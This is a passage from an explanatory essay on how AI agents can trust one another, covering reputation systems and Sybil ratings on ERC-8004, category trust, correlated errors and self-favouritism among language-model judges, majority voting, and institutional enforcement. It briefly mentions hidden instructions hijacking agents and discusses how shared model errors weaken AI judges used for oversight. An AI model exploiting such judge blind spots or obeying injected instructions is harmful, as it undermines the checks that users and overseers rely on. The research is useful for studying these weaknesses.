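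Honest newcomers have to pay these dues too, because nobody can distinguish them from cheats with new names. Friedman and Resnick found that no other arrangement does much better while names are free. N could pay its dues by giving A a discount that covers the cost of checking N's first figures. Permanent identities would make these dues unnecessary, because a cheat couldn't start again. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) cites the result as a warning that even an ideal reputation system needs plenty of honest feedback and identities that are hard to fake.

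### Trust in agent protocols

Developers now have to decide which of these kinds of evidence agents should exchange. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a framework for agents that hire each other across open networks. It treats reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history, and trust as a private threshold that each client sets for a particular job. If N's public success rate is 0.93, N passes A's threshold of 0.9 but fails the threshold of 0.99 that A would use if an error meant a loss of 100.

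Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents can improve their public record by accepting only easy work. For example, if N succeeds at 99% of easy jobs and 60% of hard ones, and 95 of its 100 jobs are easy, its overall success rate is 97%. They suggest replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials for specific skills, so that A could look for a credential in reading scans.

Tomašev and colleagues also consider what happens when B passes work to N and A can't monitor N directly, perhaps because B doesn't want to reveal its supplier. B would check N's work and sign a report on it, and A would monitor how well B checks. A trusted third party would certify B's checking process. This certification would give A separate evidence for its referral trust in B, though A would have to trust the certifier. Tomašev and colleagues propose this framework but don't test it.

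Hu and Rong compare the designs of existing agent protocols, which are shared rules that let agents from different developers find, message or pay each other. They distinguish six grounds for trust:

| Ground | What N offers A | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Its own description of its skills | N may exaggerate |
| Brief | A credential, usually signed by someone else | It may be out of date |
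| Reputation | Ratings from others | Ratings and identities may be false |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence about what it did | It costs more, and the task must be checkable |
| Stake | A deposit that it loses if it misbehaves | Someone has to detect the misbehaviour |
| Constraint | Limits on what it can do | The limits may also block useful work |

Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, A2A, relies heavily on agents' claims about themselves, because each agent publishes a card that describes its abilities. The Agent Payments Protocol, from Google, PayPal and others, adds cryptographic proof of what a user intended to buy. ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, offers public registries for identities, ratings and independent checks.

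Hu and Rong conclude that no single ground for trust is enough. They recommend proof and stakes for actions with serious consequences, credentials for first contact, and reputation as a supplement. They advise against relying on reputation alone mainly because language-model agents are easy to manipulate, and a hidden instruction can take over even an agent with an excellent record. Stakes also have limits. If N gains 5 units by cheating and clients catch a quarter of all cheats, N's deposit must be worth more than 20 units to deter cheating. A deposit does even less to prevent honest mistakes, because N can't avoid an error that it doesn't know it is making.

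### What happened when anyone could leave a rating

ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its owner or authorised operators can rate it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all the registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 feedback records:

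| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
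| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of leaving a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 12,000 of the registered agents, or 7%, had a valid file that listed a service. Even this is a generous count of active agents, since an agent can list a service that nobody uses. On Ethereum, more than half of the registrations didn't link to any file.

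The ratings also have no common scale. Some reviewers scored agents out of 5 and others out of 100, sometimes under the same label, and some used the field to record an agent's revenue. The averages therefore mean very little. They are also easy to change, because the registry accepts almost any number. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with an average of 99.9, but a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to 0. A cap of 100 would prevent this, but the typical agent would still need only one extra rating of 100 to pass an average of 90, which would cost its operator about a quarter of a cent on Base.

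Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts traced to the same original source of funds. This method could overstate the percentages of false reviewers, because a platform might pay to set up accounts for many independent users. But the largest groups gave the same scores and labels to many agents in succession, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

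The standard's designers warn about false identities and expect A to use other services that filter the reviewers, rather than trust the raw average. But Xiong and colleagues found that the systems for rating reviewers didn't exist yet, and the registry for independent checks of agents' work hadn't launched on these blockchains either. The data cover less than four months, so they show how an unprotected system began rather than how a mature one would perform. Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a verifiable payment or task, limiting the influence of accounts with a common funder, and replacing the average with a more robust measure, such as the median. With a median, an attacker would need to control about half of an agent's ratings to set its score at will.

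Someone might forge a good reputation because it reduces the number of checks an agent has to pass. If N's reputation justifies starting with parameters of 9 and 1, A can stop checking after one correct figure instead of the usual nine, which saves A 8 units. But if the reputation is false and N is right only 70% of the time, N has a 70% chance of passing the shorter trial, compared with 4% for the longer one. A should therefore keep up its random checks, and give N's reputation less weight if it can't trace the ratings to real jobs by separate clients.

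## Can trust in members become trust in a group, and the reverse?

Suppose A can't trace N's ratings to real jobs, so it ignores them. It can still see which company operates N, which model N runs on and what work N advertises. If A has used similar agents before, their results are evidence about N. Trust based on this kind of evidence is called category trust.

### From visible signs to hidden qualities

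Falcone and colleagues describe category trust with two terms from Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta. An agent's *krypta* are the hidden qualities, such as skill and attention, that determine how well it works. Its *manifesta* are the outward signs of those qualities. A trustor uses the signs to place a stranger in a category, then compares the category's typical qualities with what the task requires. People do this when they rely on a bus driver they know nothing else about.

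Falcone and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated doctors. In each of 200 rounds, a trustor received a medical task and chose a doctor for it. A score of 1 means the trustor chose the best doctor available.

| What the trustor used | Dental operation | Dental operation, conditions change results by up to 20% | Infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Its own records | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
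| Categories | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Categories and its own records | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Categories and current conditions | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

In the simulation, a trustor with only its own records had to try all 100 doctors before settling on the best one. When it also used categories, it needed about 25 rounds, because it tried only doctors with a suitable specialism. With categories alone, it found a good doctor immediately but never identified the best. Categories helped less with infections, which required no particular specialism.

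These scores show how useful good categories are, but not how to find them, because the researchers defined the categories themselves and each sign placed a doctor in the correct one.

### Learning categories from experience

*Trust beyond reputation* (Liu, Datta and Rzadca, 2011) presents StereoTrust, a model that lets the trustor form its own categories. Each group is a fuzzy set, so an agent can belong to it to any degree from 0 to 1. For example, A might be 70% sure that N runs on a certain model. The basic version uses only memberships the trustor is certain of.

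StereoTrust adds up the trustor's good and bad results with all the members of a group and applies the beta formula to the totals. If the stranger belongs to several groups, it averages their scores, weighted by the number of past jobs with each group. Suppose A has had 36 good and 4 bad results from agents on N's model, and 5 good and 5 bad from agents that N's company operates. The first group scores 37/42, or 0.88, and the second 6/12, or 0.50. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, A's trust in N is 0.80. The company gets the smaller weight because A has less experience with its agents, even if the company matters more than the model.

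The trustor chooses useful features by measuring how well each one separates good partners from bad. Suppose A knows eight agents, four reliable and four unreliable. If all the reliable ones have a table-reading tool and none of the others do, having the tool perfectly predicts reliability in this sample. If the tool is equally common among reliable and unreliable agents, it doesn't help A tell them apart.

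Liu and colleagues tested the model in a simulated community of 200 reviewers, 40% of them dishonest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the basic model's estimates were off by an average of 0.13 for honest reviewers and 0.26 for dishonest ones. It is least accurate for dishonest members of mostly honest groups, where a mistake is most dangerous.

An improved version splits each group into members that mostly served the trustor well and members that mostly didn't. The trustor then asks other agents about the stranger's success rate to see which subgroup the stranger resembles. This reduced both errors to about 0.10. On real reviews from the website Epinions, it cut the error from 0.10 to 0.05. The improvement shows that categories work best when combined with some evidence about the individual, though that evidence again comes from witnesses.

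In *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems*, Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2013) have agents learn how a partner's features relate to its behaviour. According to Liu and colleagues, an earlier version of this approach predicts a success rate directly from an agent's features, without forming explicit groups. Agents can also share what they have learned, which Burnett and colleagues call stereotypical reputation. N could then have a good or bad reputation before it has done any work.

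### How much a category should count

Suppose A's experience with a category counts as 9 good outcomes and 1 bad one. A then starts with a trust of 0.9 in a new member. If the new member's first two figures are wrong, A's trust in it falls to 9/12, or 0.75.

Whether 10 outcomes is the right weight depends on how much the members differ. If their success rates have an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ (roughly, a typical member's distance from the average), the matching beta distribution is worth

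$$n = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\sigma^2} - 1$$

outcomes in total. For an average of 0.9, this gives:

| Standard deviation | Good and bad outcomes the category is worth | Trust in a new member after two failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 89 and 10 | 0.88 |
| 0.09 | 9 and 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 1.1 and 0.1 | 0.35 |

In a uniform category, two failures are probably bad luck. In a varied one, they probably mean that A has found a bad member.

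The total number of past jobs is therefore a poor measure of how much a category should count, because A can learn a lot about the average member from many jobs and still know less about the next one. Suppose A has checked ten figures from each of ten agents, and 90 were right and 10 wrong. If A treats these results as a new member's own record, two failures reduce its trust in that member only from 0.89 to 0.88. But suppose longer records show that five of the agents are always right and the other five are right 80% of the time. The standard deviation of the agents' accuracy is then 0.10, the category should count as only 8 outcomes, and A's trust after two failures should be 0.72.

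### Unfair inferences and forged signs

A category can be accurate on average and still wrong about an individual. Suppose the record of one company's agents gives each new one a starting point of 6 good and 4 bad outcomes, but N, the newest, is right 99% of the time. N needs 31 correct figures in a row before A's trust passes 0.9, while a newcomer from the better category needs one. If A always chooses the agent with the higher starting trust, N never gets to prove itself, and A never learns that it was wrong. This harms A and is unfair to the people behind N, who lose work because of other agents' mistakes.

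Some categories are also accidents of a small sample. If A compares its eight agents on a hundred irrelevant features, and each agent has an independent 50% chance of having each feature, there is a 54% chance that at least one feature perfectly separates the reliable agents from the unreliable ones. A should test a category on new agents before relying on it.

Burnett and colleagues suggest that learned stereotypes can also help an agent detect unwanted bias in other agents' reports. For example, if a witness always rates one company's agents lower than A's own results with them justify, A can give less weight to that witness's report on the company's next agent.

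Forged signs cause the opposite error. Liu and colleagues assume that a third party maintains most profiles, which makes them hard to fake. On an open network, though, N's claim to run on a certain model may be only text that its operator typed. Suppose genuine agents on that model are right 95% of the time, and impostors 50%. If more than one in nine agents that make the claim are impostors, the group's average accuracy falls below A's threshold of 0.9. The most useful signs are easy for genuine agents to show and hard for impostors to copy.

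### Agents built on the same model

The underlying model is a natural way to group language-model agents. Two agents with the same weights can still have different instructions and tools, but they probably differ less than two doctors in the same specialism. They are also likely to share some errors, like two copies of B.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. When two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. On a second leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. There, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture about 8. More accurate models also agreed more often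 when both were wrong, even after controlling for these factors.

So A can't assume that models from different companies fail independently. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. In a wider comparison of six leading models, pairs from different providers had almost the same correlation as pairs of Gemini models. By contrast, *SynthAVE* (2026), which used panels of models to check product labels, found a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Using models from different families seems to help in some tasks, but even then the models share many errors.

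The similarity that lets A apply B's record to another agent also makes that agent a poor checker of B's work. Suppose B is right 85% of the time, and C, which is right 90% of the time, charges 1 unit to extract each figure again. If their errors are independent, C catches 90% of B's errors and prevents an average loss of 0.9 × 0.15 × 10 = 1.35 units, ignoring false alarms, which is more than the 1 unit A pays. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56 and they give the same wrong figure whenever both are wrong, C catches only half of B's errors and prevents an average loss of 0.75 units, so A would do better without the check.

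### Favouritism towards similar models

A model may also prefer work from models like itself. This is hard to measure, because a judge that often chooses its own family's responses may be choosing the better ones. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) therefore compare different judges of the same candidate. Their judges and candidates came from four older families of open-weight models, and no judge assessed its own responses.

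The Qwen judge gave Qwen candidates 62.0% of the available support, 7.6 points more than the 54.4% they received from the other three judges. The Yi judge favoured Yi candidates by the same margin, giving them 49.7% compared with 42.1% from the other judges, although 49.7% alone would seem unbiased. The difference was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama.

Familiarity may explain part of this. Responses from a judge's own family were easier for it to predict, and when Awuni and colleagues accounted for this, the measured favouritism fell by 61%. They don't claim that familiarity causes the favouritism. Their judges also chose a different winner in 55% of cases when the two responses swapped places.

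Other experiments found favouritism in different model families. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to models in their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared models by how similarly they answered questions, regardless of who made them. All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models that were more similar to them.

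Shared errors can inflate scores even if the judge has no preference among models. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When a judge's own answer was wrong, it marked other models right for giving the same answer, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong.

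If A runs on the same model as B, A's opinion of B's work is therefore weak evidence. A should compare B's figures with the filings, or ask B questions whose correct answers come from another source.

### From members to a group

Now suppose A knows three agents well and wants to predict how they will do as a team. Each is right 90% of the time. The team's success rate depends on how A combines their work:

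| How the team works | Chance of a correct result |
|---|---|
| Chain in which all three must succeed, independent errors | 72.9% |
| Majority vote, identical errors | 90.0% |
| Majority vote, error correlation of 0.56 | 93.2% |
| Majority vote, independent errors | 97.2% |
| One correct answer is enough, independent errors | 99.9% |

The chain has a 0.9³ chance of being right. An independent majority is right if all three agents or exactly two are right, which gives 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1. If the agents make identical errors, the second and third votes add nothing. The 93.2% figure assumes that all three agents share a single outcome 56% of the time and are independent otherwise. The last row also assumes that A can recognise a correct answer.

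Adding more voters can't remove the shared errors. In the case with a correlation of 0.56, even an unlimited number of agents would be right only 94.4% of the time, because they would all fail together in the other 5.6%. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) proves more generally that as votes increase, the majority's failure rate approaches the rate of failures that most voters share.

The beta formula can overstate the evidence from a vote for the same reason. Statisticians estimate the number of independent votes that n correlated ones are worth as

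$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where ρ is the average correlation between errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% if the models had voted independently given the difficulty of each item. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, which barely passes A's threshold.

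Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But shared errors also appear where answers are more clear-cut. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote couldn't identify which one.

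A vote can still be useful. On one set of questions, Hossain and colleagues' three recent models averaged 92% accuracy, and their majority vote reached 93.3%. On another set, the majority did worse than the average, at 68% against 71%. In *SynthAVE*, a panel of 21 judges was worth only about 2.6 independent votes but beat every individual judge. The best model sometimes beats the majority, but A may not know in advance which model is best. In Kohli's experiment, it was Qwen3-32B on one set of questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another.

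Adding weaker but different voters makes a panel's votes more independent but lowers their average accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones, the panel's effective size doubled from 1.9 to 3.8 independent votes. Its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the six alone and 93.3% for the three strongest.

Repeated answers from one model make a particularly weak vote. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) found that they often concentrate on a single wrong answer, which extra samples then reinforce. The paper suggests that agents can do better by exchanging reasons, because the others can verify a correct argument. For A, this means asking each agent for its figure and the line of the filing it came from.

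Structure matters just as much when A judges members by their team's record. Suppose a team of three has been right 90% of the time, and A wants to hire one member to work alone. If the members are equally good and err independently, each was right about 97% of the time if the team worked as a chain, but only about 80% of the time if it decided by majority vote.

If A only wants to use the whole team, it can keep a tally of the team's finished work, as it would for a single agent. But it needs to know the team's structure if something changes. Suppose one of the three agents leaves, and its replacement is right only 60% of the time. The chain's success rate falls from 72.9% to 48.6%, but the independent vote's falls only from 97.2% to 91.8%.

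### Is a group a trustee in its own right?

A tally treats the team as a single trustee, but philosophers disagree about whether a group can be one. In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), Katherine Hawley doubted that the distinction between trust and mere reliance applies to groups. If it doesn't, "trusting" a group may just mean relying on it.

In *Trusting Groups*, Matthew Bennett accepts that Hawley shifted the burden of proof to those who want to keep the idea of trust in groups, but argues that they can meet it. He uses a commitment account of trust, a kind of account Hawley had defended for individuals. On her version, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to keep it. An organisation can make commitments that no single member has made. For example, a delivery company still owes its customer a parcel if the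 driver who collected it resigns.

This reply works better for some teams of agents than for others. If a company promises A accurate figures and assigns three agents to the job, the company's commitment still holds if those agents are replaced. If A picks three agents from a marketplace and counts their votes, the only promises may be the ones each agent made individually. A can still rely on the vote, but there isn't much of a group for A to trust.

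A group can also reach conclusions that most of its members reject. Suppose three agents judge whether a company can repay its debts. They agree that the company can repay them only if its cash flow covers the interest and a bank will renew its loan.

| | Does cash flow cover the interest? | Will a bank renew the loan? | Can the company repay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
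| Second agent | Yes | No | No |
| Third agent | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the team votes on the two reasons and draws the conclusion from the results, it reports that the company can repay, although two of its three members think it can't. If the team votes directly on the conclusion, it reports that the company can't repay. Christian List and Philip Pettit use cases like this in *Group Agency* (2011) to argue that a group's attitudes aren't simply a summary of its members' attitudes. Even if A doesn't accept that the team has a mind of its own, it needs to know the team's procedure as well as its members' beliefs to predict the team's answer.

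### Reputations that outlast the members

The economist David Kreps's *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990) explains why a firm can be trustworthy even if everyone in it will soon leave. Suppose each owner runs the firm for one period and earns 10 by serving a client honestly or 15 by cheating. An owner with nothing to lose would cheat. But if the firm has a good name, the owner can sell that name to a successor, and it is worthless if clients learn of any cheating. The owner then earns more by being honest if the name sells for more than 5. The successor will pay for it because clients trust a firm with a good name.

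A lasting name could also sustain cooperation when B's operator often replaces B. If A keeps its record under the operator's name, the record carries over after each replacement, and the discount factor in the earlier example rises from 0.45 to 0.9, above the 0.5 needed. But the operator now has the incentive to cooperate, and it can protect its name only if it can control how its agents behave. Kreps's argument also depends on clients finding out about cheating, and it fails if everyone knows which owner will be the last.

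A shared name can harm newcomers too. Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) models a group's reputation as the sum of its members' individual reputations. Clients see each member's record only imperfectly, so they also judge a member by what the group has done. Newcomers are therefore judged partly on things that happened before they joined. Liu and colleagues cite this paper as part of the inspiration for StereoTrust, which also estimates a stranger's trustworthiness from its group.

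Tirole's main result is that a bad reputation can sustain itself. In the earlier example, the company's new agents need 31 correct figures in a row to earn A's reliance. If a typical job has only 20, careful work can't earn a newcomer that reliance before the job ends. An operator that cares only about its payoff may then not spend money on careful work. Its next agents perform badly, which confirms the company's bad reputation. A group can suffer for a bad period long after the members responsible have left, and a short improvement may not restore its reputation. A can reduce this problem by keeping detailed records of individual agents, so that a good newcomer doesn't have to wait for the whole group to improve.

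Good reputations can mislead in the same way. When a developer releases a new model under a familiar name, users may expect it to work as well as the old one, although its weights are new. The name is useful evidence only if the developer's earlier releases were consistently good.

In *Does Trust Matter?* (1998), Akbar Zaheer, Bill McEvily and Vincenzo Perrone surveyed 107 relationships between buyers and suppliers in electrical equipment manufacturing. They measured a buyer's trust in its contact at the supplier separately from its trust in the supplier as a firm. The two kinds of trust were related but distinct, and they played different roles in negotiations and performance. Trust in the firm was more directly connected with how well the relationship performed. The survey can't show whether that trust improved performance, because good performance also builds trust.

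A should likewise keep separate records for B and for B's operator. Chen's experiment shows why. After one teammate failed, Claude Opus 4.6 checked the whole team more, which makes sense only if the failure is evidence about the others. If B misread one unusual table, A should mainly lower its trust in B. If B was using an outdated version of a tool that the operator supplies to all its agents, A should also lower its trust in the operator. When B is replaced, A can start from the operator's record with the new agent. This is reasonable if the operator tests its agents before deploying them, but not if B was just a lucky choice.

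## What is an agent trusting when it trusts an institution?

Suppose A gets next quarter's figures from an agent it doesn't know, through a marketplace that tests extraction agents, fines them for errors and expels the worst. The marketplace is an institution, which is a lasting set of rules and roles with some means of monitoring or enforcing them.

### Trust in systems

Niklas Luhmann distinguished trust in persons from trust in systems, such as money. A shopkeeper who accepts a banknote needn't trust the customer, only the monetary system that makes the note spendable tomorrow.

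Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, use this sociology to explain public trust in AI. People can't assess every expert and machine they depend on, so they count on a system's own safeguards. Knowles and Richards use "institution" to mean the rules that organisations follow and the resources for enforcing those rules, not the organisations themselves. For A, the equivalent is the marketplace's tests, fines and appeals, rather than the company that owns the website.

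People still meet an institution through its representatives. The sociologist Anthony Giddens called these meetings access points. A patient, for example, meets the medical system through a doctor, whose conduct affects how far the patient trusts medicine in general. Knowles and Richards add that good conduct builds trust in the institution only if the representative visibly draws on its rules. They also expect trust to fall if nobody punishes rule-breakers, or if the system depends on the goodwill of a few powerful people.

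B is one of A's access points to the marketplace. B's politeness is poor evidence that the marketplace is trustworthy, because a language model can easily be polite. A would learn more by reporting a wrong figure and seeing whether the marketplace imposes the fine set by its rules.

In 1986, the sociologist Lynne Zucker described three sources of trust in the American economy between 1840 and 1920. Process-based trust comes from past exchanges, like A's record of B. Characteristic-based trust, a form of category trust, comes from a partner's background, such as family or ethnicity. Institution-based trust comes from formal structures such as licences and insurance. Zucker argued that migration and business failures disrupted the first two, and that formal structures developed to replace them. Open networks of agents have a similar problem, since partners change often and can fake the signs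 of belonging to a category.

Harrison McKnight and colleagues later divided institution-based trust into two beliefs. *Structural assurance* is the belief that safeguards such as contracts, regulations and guarantees make success likely. *Situational normality* is the belief that everything is in proper order. A fraudulent marketplace can easily look normal, so A should give more weight to guarantees. Suppose the marketplace promises that if a wrong figure is discovered, it will refund 6 of the 10 units A lost, and A is 90% sure it will pay. A then loses an average of 4.6 units per error. Because A has less to lose, it can stop checking once its trust in B reaches 0.78 instead of 0.9, even though B's work is no better than before.

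### Is assurance a kind of trust?

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi would say that A doesn't trust B in this case. He reserved "trust" for expectations based on a partner's character and intentions, and called expectations based on incentives "assurance". In his example, a man has a device in his throat that will release a thousand needles if he breaks a promise. Everyone can count on his word without having to think well of him.

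Russell Hardin, by contrast, held that we trust people when we believe they have an interest in taking our interests into account, usually because they want the relationship to continue. On this view, incentives are a reason for trust rather than a substitute for it. Ramchurn and colleagues use the word even more broadly, since their system-level trust covers agents that the rules force to be trustworthy.

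The disagreement is partly about words. If trust is an expectation strong enough to act on, A can trust B to deliver correct figures whatever B's reason for doing so. But Yamagishi's distinction matters when the incentives change. Suppose all agents are right 95% of the time inside the marketplace, where errors bring fines. Outside it, half are still right 95% of the time, but the other half are right only 25% of the time. B's 18 correct figures inside the marketplace then don't help A tell which half B belongs to. If A hires B privately, it should expect B to be right only 60% of the time.

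Assurance also depends on trust in something else. The device in the man's throat has to work, and nobody must be able to switch it off. A has the same concern about the marketplace. Suppose it is 90% sure that the marketplace enforces its rules, and that B is right 95% of the time if it does and 60% of the time if it doesn't. A should expect B to be right with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.915$$

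This is just above A's threshold of 0.9, so A can use the figure unchecked. If A were only 80% sure of the marketplace, the result would be 0.88 and A should check. The decision depends on whether A's trust in the institution exceeds about 0.86, so the institution is itself a trustee.

When an agent trusts others because of their institution, one agent's behavior can also affect its trust in the rest, even if they have never met. If A finds an error in B's first figure, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the marketplace works from 0.90 to 0.53. A's trust in B falls to 0.79, as does its trust in every other agent there that it had judged only by the marketplace's rules. Trust would fall less if the marketplace had a long record of good work, but if enforcement does fail, A's partners may all get worse at once.

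### Rules that block and rules that punish

Ramchurn and colleagues describe three ways to build system-level trust. A protocol can make honesty each agent's best choice, a reputation mechanism can spread news of bad conduct, and a trusted third party can certify agents before they enter.

The Vickrey auction is one such protocol. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose A values an hour on a fast computer at 10 units, and the other bids are 7 and 5. If A bids 10, it wins and pays 7. Bidding 8 wouldn't lower the price. If A bid 6, it would lose the auction and miss an hour worth 10 units that it could have bought for 7. Bidding above 10 would risk paying more than the hour is worth. A therefore has no reason to lie about what the hour is worth to it, and the seller doesn't need to trust it to be honest.

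Electronic institutions extend this idea to whole organisations of software agents. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) explains that these systems specify the roles agents can take, the messages they can send and the order of events, but not each agent's internal design. Research on electronic institutions distinguishes *regimentation*, which makes a forbidden action impossible, from *enforcement*, which detects the action and punishes it. *Meta-governance* covers how the rules change when they fail.

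A marketplace can regiment the form of B's work. For example, it can reject any figure without a unit and a page number, which would prevent many confusions between thousands and millions. It can't reject every wrong figure this way, because it would need the correct figure for comparison. Roles have similar limits. Ramchurn and colleagues describe an accountant agent that reports fictitious profits without stepping outside its role. An institution has to detect violations afterwards when a program can't block them in advance.

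### When does a penalty deter?

A penalty deters cheating if a cheat can expect to lose at least as much as it gains. Let g be the gain, S the penalty and p the chance that the institution detects the cheating and imposes the penalty. The condition is

$$pS \ge g, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p \ge \frac{g}{S}$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier, an agent gains 2 points by cheating a cooperative partner. If the penalty is 5 points, the institution has to catch at least 40% of cheats to cancel the expected gain from cheating. If it also takes back the 2 points, a caught cheat loses 7 points in total, and catching 29% is enough.

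False alarms make deterrence harder. If the institution also punishes honest agents with probability f, they lose fS on average, so the condition becomes (p − f)S ≥ g. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the institution in the example has to catch 50% of cheats instead of 40%.

A higher penalty can make up for weaker detection, but only up to what the agent has to lose. With a penalty of 20, the institution would need to catch only 10% of cheats. But if B's operator can abandon B and register a new agent for 3 units, the real penalty is 3, and the institution has to catch two-thirds of cheats.

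The condition also assumes that agents respond to incentives. A fine, like a deposit, does little to prevent honest mistakes, so the marketplace still needs its entrance test.

### Merchants, records and judges

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) examines how an institution can enforce its judgments without a state's backing. Its setting is the medieval trade fair, where a merchant could promise good cloth, deliver poor cloth later and never return.

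They first show that traders wouldn't need an institution if everyone knew everyone else's history. In their model, two honest traders earn 1 each, and two cheats earn 0. If only one cheats, it earns α, and its victim loses β. The community punishes a cheat through its next partner, who cheats it in return. If the offender trades honestly while this happens, it regains its good standing. With a discount factor of δ, the system works if

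$$\delta(1+\beta) \ge \alpha - 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \delta(1+\beta) \ge \beta$$

The first condition makes cheating unprofitable, because a trader that cheats gains α − 1 now and loses 1 + β in its next trade. The second makes it worthwhile for the offender to accept its punishment, because resisting would save it β now but bring the same punishment next time. If α is 2 and β is 1, δ must be at least 0.5. Neither condition requires the same two traders to meet again.

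The difficulty is the cost of information. In a community of 1,000 traders, news of each trade would have to reach 998 others. In the system that Milgrom and colleagues describe, the traders need to consult only a judge who keeps records:

1. Before a trade, each merchant pays the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. If neither has one, they trade.
3. A merchant who has been honest but suffers a loss through cheating can bring a case, provided that merchant made the query in step 1.
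4. The judge orders the cheat to pay damages.
5. If the cheat doesn't pay, the judge records this, and other merchants stop dealing honestly with the cheat.

Step 3 gives merchants a reason to pay for the query. Without it, each would prefer to leave the checking to others. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, study the same problem and propose giving a bad reputation to anyone who doesn't help pay for the assessment system. The law merchant, as historians call this private commercial law, instead withholds legal protection from merchants who don't pay for the query. Its record contains only the judge's own decisions, so it is harder to fill with false praise than an open registry of ratings.

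A simplified version of the model shows how large the damages J must be. Let g be the gain from cheating, C the cost of bringing a case, Q the cost of a query and v the extra amount that a merchant in good standing earns from each trade. Then

$$\max(g, C) \le J \le \frac{\delta(v-Q)}{1-\delta}$$

If J is less than g, cheating is profitable, and if J is less than C, victims won't bring cases. If J is above the upper limit, a cheat does better by leaving the system than by paying.

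Suppose honest trade earns 3 points, cheating earns 5 and an outcast earns 1, so that g and v are both 2. If a query costs 0.1 and δ is 0.9, good standing is worth 17.1 points. Any damages between 2 and 17.1 will work, as long as bringing a case costs less than the damages. But if merchants trade so rarely that δ is 0.5, good standing is worth only 1.9, and any damages large enough to deter cheating are more than a cheat would pay to keep it.

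The judge has to be honest too. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who threatens to ruin an honest trader's reputation unless the trader pays a bribe. They show that the system can survive some of these threats, but don't claim it can survive all of them. The fee for queries helps because it gives the judge an income even when there are no disputes. If fees bring in 2 points per round and δ is 0.9, the judge's future income is worth 18 points. If demanding a bribe has a 25% chance of ending that income, the expected loss is 4.5 points, so the judge has reason not to demand a bribe smaller than that.

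The model shows that a judge without police could support honest trade, but the fairs are weak evidence that one did. In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie find that public institutions enforced contracts at the Champagne fairs, the most famous of these fairs, and that the fairs' success and decline depended on the policies of public authorities. Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* mentions research that questions whether the law merchant ever existed as a legal code.

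### Why agents adopt a public judgment

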